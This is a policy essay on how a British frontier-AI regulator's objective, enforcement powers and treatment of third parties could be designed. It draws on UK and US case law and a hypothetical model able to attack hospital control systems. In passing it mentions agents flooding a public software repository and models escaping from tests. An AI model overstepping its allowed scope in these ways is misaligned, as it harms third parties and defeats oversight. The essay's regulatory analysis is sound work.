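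Officials can make the word more concrete without changing the Act. HSE assesses risks to hypothetical people, such as a child who is always at home in the house nearest to a major hazard. An AI regulator could do the same for an intensive-care patient in a hospital with out-of-date software, or a small company that stores its customers' records on a rented server. Developers would then have to show how their models might affect each one.

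Codes of practice help as well. HSE inspectors probably make most of their judgements by comparing a company's precautions with established good practice, so they seldom have to calculate anything. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar progression for frontier AI, in which regulators begin with broad principles and close oversight, then add more specific rules as they learn what works. It concedes that principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce.

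Good practice in a young industry may still be inadequate, though. If every developer isolates its test agents badly, a regulator that compares developers with one another will be satisfied with all of them. HSE warns its inspectors that even a universal practice may not reduce risks enough.

### What about the benefits lost by delay?

Even when an objective mentions only harm, the test of reasonable practicability already includes some of the good a model could do. The revenue a developer loses during a delay is part of its sacrifice. That revenue roughly reflects what customers would have paid for the model, but leaves out any benefit they would have received beyond the price.

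Delaying a model's release can also lead to deaths. When a safety measure moves a risk from one group to another, HSE counts the added risk against the measure's benefit. If a factory installs fans that blow fumes out of a workshop and into the street, the added danger to passers-by counts against the benefit to workers. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to a model that finds security flaws in hospital software. If a six-month delay would prevent four expected deaths from misuse but leave flaws unfixed that would cause three, the benefit of the delay is one life rather than four.

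A model that might speed up cancer research is a harder case, because cancer has nothing to do with the danger the regulator is trying to reduce. A regulator that refused to consider cancer patients would be protecting one group of third parties by neglecting another. It should count their deaths, but require the same standard of evidence as it does for deaths from misuse. Developers would often not meet that standard, since the benefits of future research are at least as hard to estimate as the risks.

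### A model clause

An objective that follows these choices might read:

> 1. The Regulator's principal objective is to protect persons from serious harm arising from the development, testing, storage, release or use of frontier models.
> 2. "Persons" includes existing and future persons anywhere, and in particular those who do not use the model in question.
> 3. "Serious harm" means death, serious injury, serious damage to property or data, or serious disruption of an essential service. It does not include losses from lawful competition.
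> 4. The Regulator must not permit a developer to create a risk of serious harm above the tolerable limit, whatever the benefits.
> 5. The Secretary of State must set the tolerable limit by regulations within 12 months, after publishing the advice of the Regulator and AISI. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.
> 6. Below the limit, the Regulator must ensure that developers reduce the risk of serious harm so far as is reasonably practicable. A developer that refuses a measure must prove that it is not reasonably practicable.
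> 7. When deciding whether to delay or prohibit an activity, the Regulator must take into account any serious harm that doing so would cause, and must require the same standard of evidence for that harm as for the harm it seeks to prevent.
> 8. Where two measures protect persons equally well, the Regulator must prefer the one that costs developers and users less.
> 9. No order may apply the growth duty to the Regulator.

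Subsection 5 is the easiest to undermine. A minister could set a lenient limit, or miss the deadline and leave no limit to enforce under subsection 4. Parliament could reduce the danger by writing a temporary limit into the Act, such as HSE's 1 in 5,000 for accidents that could kill 50 or more people.

The temporary limit also applies to each developer separately. If ten developers each created a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster, all would comply, but the public would face a total chance of about 1 in 500. Ministers could instead set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers. Developers would then argue about their shares, and there might be none left for a new company.

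Subsection 3 leaves out small losses, even when there are many of them. If criminals used a model to steal £100 from each of a million people, the total would be £100 million, but a developer could argue that nobody had suffered serious harm. Adding "individually or in total" would cover the thefts, but it would also bring in many other small complaints.

Subsection 7 will work only if the regulator has staff who can assess developers' claims that their models save lives. Subsection 2 covers people anywhere, but it would not have affected a test that an American developer ran in the United States.

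## Enforcing the objective, and powers over established developers

Making a regulator pursue its objective is a separate problem from making developers obey the regulator. A regulator can neglect even a well-written objective, for example because it has too few engineers or is afraid of upsetting a minister who wants a developer to build its next data centre.

A British hospital that asked a court to make a negligent AI regulator protect it would probably lose, even though a judge can, on judicial review, quash a public body's decision, declare that it has broken the law or order it to perform a duty. An American hospital might not get a hearing.

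### Target duties in Britain

In the late 1980s, between 400 and 500 children in Stepney, east London, had no school place. The Education Act 1944 required the local education authority to secure enough schools for its area, but in *ex parte Ali* (1990) Lord Justice Woolf held that the shortage did not automatically put the authority in breach. He called its obligation a "target duty", meaning a broad duty that allows for some failure to reach the standard. Its compliance depended on whether it had taken the steps the Act required to fix the shortage.

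*R (G) v Barnet London Borough Council* (2003), a House of Lords case, concerned three families. In one, a mother in Lambeth and her two autistic children, aged nine and seven, lived in a ground-floor flat beside a road, and the children tended to run out of the front door and climb through the windows. Official assessments found that the family needed to move. The mother asked for an order compelling the council to find them a suitable home under section 17 of the Children Act 1989, which requires councils to safeguard and promote the welfare of children in need.

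The Court of Appeal had refused, treating section 17 as a target duty owed to children in general, which a court could not enforce, according to CASCAIDr's *A v Lambeth London Borough Council (The Times, 25 November 2001) (CA)* (2017). The Lords agreed by three to two that the duty was general, as the social work magazine Community Care reported. In dissent, Lord Nicholls wrote that "a power need not be exercised, but a duty must be discharged". The majority's reading left the council with something closer to a power than a duty towards any particular child.

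Putting a number in the law may not make a duty easier to enforce. NHS England has to "make arrangements to ensure" that at least 92% of certain patients have been waiting less than 18 weeks for treatment. By April 2023, only 58.3% of referrals to the consultant-led services it commissions directly met that standard. In *AA & Ors v National Health Commissioning Board* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that this too was a target duty. NHS England depends on hospitals to treat the patients, strikes and staff shortages can defeat its plans, and it owes the duty to the whole population. The court also recorded the trial judge's worry that an order would move money from some patients to others, and that a court lacks the information and expertise to judge whether that would be an improvement.

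All of this applies to subsection 6 of the model clause, under which the regulator must "ensure that developers reduce" risks. Developers run the models, the regulator owes the duty to everyone, and a judge would not want to decide how it should use its engineers. Other parts of the clause would be easier to enforce:

| Duty in the model clause | Would a court enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Ministers must set the tolerable limit within 12 months (subsection 5) | Probably, because it has a date and a minister can meet it |
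| The regulator must not permit a risk above the limit (subsection 4) | Yes, if the regulator itself accepts that the risk is above the limit |
| The regulator must ensure that developers reduce risks below the limit (subsection 6) | Seldom, unless its inaction was irrational |

Courts enforce duties owed to a particular person more firmly. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Imam) v London Borough of Croydon* (2023) concerned a council's duty to house a homeless individual, and whether a shortage of money should affect a judge's decision to order the council to comply. Landmark Chambers' *Key Supreme Court judgment concerning homelessness and the enforcement of statutory duties* lists some of the relevant factors, including whether the council has a contingency fund, how long the breach has lasted and how it affects the claimant. Even for a duty of this kind, the judge has discretion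 over whether to make the order.

An AI statute could include a similarly specific duty. If someone gave the regulator credible evidence that a model exceeded the limit, the regulator would have 14 days to decide whether to act and to send that person its reasons. A court could enforce the deadline without reallocating the regulator's budget. The hospital would get an answer, even if the regulator decided not to act.

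In Britain, getting into court is the easier part of a legal challenge. A claimant needs only a "sufficient interest" in the matter, and in 1994 the High Court let a campaign group, the World Development Movement, challenge British aid for a dam in Malaysia even though its members had no personal stake in it. But claimants normally have three months at most to apply, and those who lose usually pay the other side's costs.

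### Who may sue in the United States

American courts are more reluctant to question a regulator's inaction. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from executing people with drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that agencies have limited staff and must choose which violations to pursue, and that an agency that does nothing is generally not coercing anyone. The presumption does not hold if Congress has set guidelines for when the agency must act.

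The point about coercion makes sense from a developer's side, because a regulator that leaves a dangerous model alone has not interfered with anybody's liberty or property. But that decision may still expose third parties to harm, such as a hospital that is later attacked with the model's help.

A claimant in a federal court also needs standing, a personal stake in the dispute. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservationists challenged a rule that exempted American-funded projects abroad from a duty to consult about endangered species. Two of them had visited the animals' habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return some day. The Supreme Court required a concrete injury that had happened or was imminent, that the defendant's conduct had caused, and that a ruling was likely to remedy. The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue, but Congress could not remove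 these requirements. The Court added that standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish for people who object to how the government regulates somebody else. Every third party in frontier AI is in that position.

The Court applied the same reasoning in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors who opposed abortion challenged the FDA's decisions to relax its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone, which they neither prescribed nor took. All nine justices held that the doctors lacked standing to sue because the links between the FDA's decisions and any injury to them were too speculative or remote.

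A hospital could have a stronger claim to sue than those doctors if it showed that attackers were already using a model against similar hospitals. But before the first attack, a judge might well call its fear speculative. Congress could weaken the presumption in *Chaney* by requiring the regulator to act in defined circumstances, such as whenever a model escapes from a test. But it could not give the right to sue to people who have suffered no injury and face none soon.

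### Substitutes for a lawsuit

Courts will seldom press the regulator on third parties' behalf, so somebody else has to. Financial law requires the FCA to maintain a panel representing consumers and other panels representing firms, and to consider what they tell it. An AI statute could create a panel to represent people who do not use the models. Its members might include a hospital security manager and an insurer. They might also include a volunteer who maintains free software, because OpenAI's agents flooded a public software repository in May 2026.

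Such a panel would need enforceable rights to see confidential incident reports, receive a written answer to its advice within 28 days, and start a judicial review at public expense. Third parties are too scattered to elect its members, and if a minister chose them all, the panel might defer to the minister. Hospital associations, insurers and software foundations could each nominate a member instead. Super-complaints would let other organisations raise dangers that the panel had missed.

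A duty to give reasons should cover refusals to act as well as orders. When a regulator restricts a model, the developer complains and newspapers report it, but a decision not to restrict one can go unnoticed. If the regulator had to publish its reasons, the panel could check them against the evidence. Publishing some reasons would also reveal to attackers which hospitals were vulnerable, so the panel would need a fuller version than the public.

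Annual reports to Parliament are less useful if the regulator can choose which statistics to include. The Act should require a few that show how the regulator treats third parties, such as the number of near misses and the time between the first evidence of a serious risk and the regulator's response. This would partly correct the tendency Biber described for agencies to neglect work that outsiders cannot measure. If the average response took five months, for example, a select committee could ask why. The committee could not order the regulator to act faster, however, and it would usually learn of a disaster only after it had happened. By then, a duty to investigate regulatory failure would also apply.

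Funding probably matters more than any of these, because a panel cannot scrutinise tests that were never run for lack of staff. A minister who cannot change the regulator's objective can still cut its budget. To prevent this, the Act could set a levy by formula. If the developers it covered spent £40 billion a year on frontier models, a levy of 0.2% of that spending would raise £80 million. Developers would owe it whether or not the regulator approved their models, and Parliament could set a minimum in case the industry shrank. Hourly fees would be worse, because a government can cap them to hurry a safety review, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's experience shows.

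### Ministers and the competition regulator

Ministers can also change a regulator's behaviour without altering its statute or budget. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a duty to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. In January 2025 the government, which wanted regulators to do more for growth, removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, and replaced him on an interim basis with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. In May 2025 ministers issued a strategic steer asking the CMA to support growth and investment. The steer was not binding, and the CMA's statutory duty to consumers did not change.

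There is a reasonable case for what ministers did, since they answer to voters for the economy and a chair whom nobody could remove might pursue a mistaken policy for years. But an official at an AI regulator who had seen a chair lose the job over growth would probably consider growth before delaying a popular model, even if the Act exempted the regulator from the growth duty.

An AI statute could give the chair a single seven-year term and allow dismissal only for incapacity or misconduct, with the reasons laid before Parliament. It could also ban ministers from directing or steering the regulator on particular developers. Ministers would keep their power to set the tolerable limit but would have to use it openly, through regulations that both Houses can reject.

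### Designating powerful firms

The CMA's digital markets regime offers a way to control established companies. It comes from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 and came into force in January 2025. It works in three stages:

1. The CMA investigates a firm and may designate it as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. Steptoe's *The UK's Competition and Markets Authority prepares to regulate Apple and Google* explains that the firm must meet both financial thresholds and qualitative criteria. Its turnover must exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in Britain, and it must have substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance.
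2. The CMA can then impose conduct requirements, which are rules written for that firm. They must be proportionate and serve "fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency", as Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* puts it.
3. If the firm breaks a requirement, the CMA can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. People who suffer loss from the breach can sue.

In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having strategic market status in general search. On 22 October it gave Apple and Google the same status in mobile platforms for five years. It found that phone owners rarely switch between the two platforms and that developments in AI were unlikely to end either company's market power within that period. According to SCL's *CMA confirms Apple and Google have strategic market status in mobile platforms*, designation was not a finding of wrongdoing and imposed no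 immediate requirements.

The CMA proposed its first conduct requirements for Google in January 2026, "after considerable delay", according to Macfarlanes' *The CMA’s SMS investigations into Apple and Google*. Apple and Google both offered voluntary commitments. The CMA's *Google’s mobile platform* shows that Google's final commitments on mobile, which cover how it reviews and ranks apps and uses data, were published on 1 April 2026. That was more than 14 months after the investigation began, long enough for a frontier developer to release several models.

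The regime would also do nothing for a hospital hacked using a model, because the Act defines all three purposes by reference to "users or potential users" of the designated activity. App developers count as users of Google's platform, so the commitments could help them, but none of the definitions covers third parties who don't use the platform.

An AI regulator could still borrow the structure. If it designated a developer in advance, without accusing it of anything, the two would not have to argue during an emergency about whether the Act applied. The regulator could also write requirements to suit how that developer isolates its agents or guards its weights. Designation would have to depend on the danger a developer's models could pose to outsiders rather than on its market power, and it should cover all of the developer's models, including unreleased ones.

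### A dangerous model with 20 million users

Delaying a release is fairly simple, because nobody has come to rely on the model yet. Suppose instead that 20 million people already use a model that a British developer released eight months ago. University researchers discover that it can break into a control system that runs power and ventilation in 150 hospitals, none of which uses the model. (The case and its figures are invented.)

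The regulator needs access within a day or two to the model without its safety filters, the developer's own test results, and logs showing whether anyone has tried the attack. It should have the power to demand these, because it can't rely on developers to provide them voluntarily. Mondaq reports that Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before its release, a first for a major model. The logs raise a privacy problem, since they contain millions of people's conversations. The regulator could have the developer search them for signs of the attack, and the law could require a judge's permission before the regulator reads an individual user's records.

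AISI then tries the attack 500 times and succeeds 30 times, or 6%. To compare this with the tolerable limit, the regulator has to estimate:

> yearly risk = chance that a capable group tries × chance that it gets in × chance that 50 or more people die

If the first and last of these are each 1 in 10, the yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.06 × 0.1, or about 1 in 1,700. But an attacker who fails can try again. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of getting in at least once rises from 6% to about 95%, and the yearly risk rises to about 1 in 100. The regulator doesn't have to wait for the developer and AISI to agree on which figure is more realistic, because both are well above the temporary limit of 1 in 5,000 suggested for the model clause.

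The regulator should be able to make an interim order before its investigation ends. A sensible test would be whether it has reasonable grounds to believe that the risk exceeds the limit and that waiting would expose people to serious harm. The order should be as narrow as safety allows. For example, if the risk comes from a tool that lets the model act on other computers, and only 40,000 customers use it, the order could give the developer 24 hours to switch off that tool while the chatbot keeps running for everybody else. The order could lapse after 28 days unless the regulator renewed it with up-to-date evidence.

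If the developer could not separate the tool from the model, the regulator would have to suspend the model altogether. Cost would not be a defence once the risk exceeded the limit, just as cost is not considered under the American backfit rule when a reactor lacks adequate protection. Suspension could also hurt people, for example if an ambulance service uses the model to direct its crews. Subsection 4 of the model clause forbids the regulator to permit the risk, while subsection 7 requires it to take account of serious harm that its order would cause. The clause does not specify which prevails. Parliament could resolve this by letting the regulator keep a restricted version running for named essential services for a few weeks while they switch.

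The developer should then choose how to mitigate the risk, because it knows the model best. Reducing the risk enough by retraining alone would be difficult. If attackers could still make 50 attempts, the success rate would have to fall from 6% to about 0.04% to bring the risk down to 1 in 5,000. AISI would need roughly 7,500 trials without a success to be 95% confident that the developer had reached that rate. Updating the hospitals' control systems might be far easier. At £10,000 each, 150 updates would cost £1.5 million, and the regulator should be able to make the developer pay. Officials would warn the hospitals and the system's manufacturer privately before anyone published the flaw.

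The developer should have a quick appeal to a specialist tribunal, but the order should stay in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it. Otherwise any developer could delay an order by appealing. Under the digital markets regime, the tribunal reviews most CMA decisions on the same limited grounds as a judicial review, but reconsiders fines in full. The same division would suit AI, since judges are better placed to decide whether a fine is fair than whether a model is safe. The panel for third parties should have the same right to appeal if the regulator refuses to make an order or lifts one too soon.

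If attackers reach a hospital before the repair is finished, the hospital should be able to recover its losses from a developer that broke the order or hid test results, without also proving negligence. If the developer had complied fully, the hospital might have no claim, but an industry-funded scheme could compensate at least the injured patients. The developer should not receive compensation for sales lost under an order made in good faith. If a 28-day order cost the developer £3 million a day, the total would be £84 million, and a regulator with a budget of £80 million would hesitate to act if it might have to pay that.

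### Foreign developers and public weights

Much of this plan depends on Britain being able to enforce its rules against the developer. An American developer might refuse to hand over its logs, and blocking its service in Britain would not stop attackers abroad. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, point out that Britain lacks both America's direct influence over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets.

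Britain still has some power over foreign developers. Apple and Google are American, and both offered the CMA commitments rather than face requirements alone. A statute could require a developer that wants British customers to appoint a legal representative in Britain, accept inspections and provide a financial guarantee to cover fines and compensation for victims. This would work only while the British market was worth more to the developer than the cost of complying. If a safeguard would cost £500 million a year worldwide and British sales earned a profit of £200 million, the developer might leave. Britain would then depend on regulators abroad, so the Act should let its regulator share evidence with them quickly. The best immediate way to protect the 150 hospitals would be to update their systems, which does not require the developer's consent.

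Updating the hospitals' systems would also be the main remedy if the developer had published the model's weights, because the regulator could not recall the copies people already had. It could order British websites to stop hosting the weights and cloud companies to stop running the model for unvetted customers, which would slow down careless attackers.

The regulator should therefore be able to charge the developer that made the irreversible release for the cost of defending third parties. In this case £1.5 million would be a small bill. It would be much larger if a million businesses used the flawed software, and a volunteer group or university that had released the weights could not pay it. If an assessment before release found a serious danger, the regulator could require insurance or a guarantee.

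### Would strict rules protect established developers?

Testing, inspections and guarantees are expensive, and the largest developers can best afford them. On 15 September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in Washington that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. In business, a moat is a barrier to competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name a company. But days earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development and a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss safety.

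Ferguson's warning is strongest against the combination he described, in which developers help write expensive rules and also agree on when to release their models. Three developers who could do both could shut out a newcomer and raise their prices. Safety doesn't seem to require that combination. According to Mondaq's article, American authorities said in 2014 that companies could share technical information about cyber threats, and officials from both parties think existing law allows genuine cooperation on safety. Agreements about the pace of development are harder to fit within the 2014 statement. A public regulator could avoid this problem by ordering a delay itself, so that competitors wouldn't have to agree on one.

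Regulation alone can still entrench large companies, as Ferguson had argued before he became chairman. He said that a "knee-jerk" response to AI would favour "Big Tech incumbents", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump FTC Pick Wants to Avoid AI Crackdown, Target ‘Censorship’*. If compliance costs every developer £20 million a year, a company with revenue of £20 billion loses 0.1% of it, while a newcomer with revenue of £100 million loses 20%. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, has accused established companies of trying to shape the rules in this way. (Cohere would benefit from lighter ones.)

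Safety rules may not be the main barrier, though. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and saw bigger risks to it in the supply of chips, power and construction. A newcomer that needs £2 billion of computing power to train a frontier model is unlikely to give up because testing adds £20 million. That sum would matter more to a company that had found a much cheaper way to build one.

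The usual solution is a size threshold, as in the American state laws. This spares small companies but is a poor fit for an objective of protecting third parties, because the 150 hospitals are in the same danger whether the developer has 5,000 employees or 50. A threshold can also discourage growth. If full duties costing £20 million began at £500 million of revenue, a developer earning £499 million would have good reason to stay below the threshold.

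Scaling the duties to risk would work better. Every developer of a frontier model could take a standard screening test, which might cost £200,000. If the test found no dangerous capability, the developer would have little more to do. If it found one, the full duties would apply whatever the developer's size. Fees could still depend on size, so that large developers paid most of the levy and AISI tested small developers' models free of charge. A small company with a dangerous model would face a heavy burden, but exempting it would pass that burden to the people the model might injure.

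Screening would miss some dangers, because a model can look harmless until somebody connects it to new tools. The regulator would have to repeat the tests after release, including on models that passed easily.

Regulators might shield established developers from competition most by being too lenient with them. If strict standards applied only to new models, a company whose model was already in use could go on selling it without the safeguards that a newcomer had to build. A regulator with the power to order changes to existing models can protect third parties from those models and hold established developers to the same standards as their challengers.
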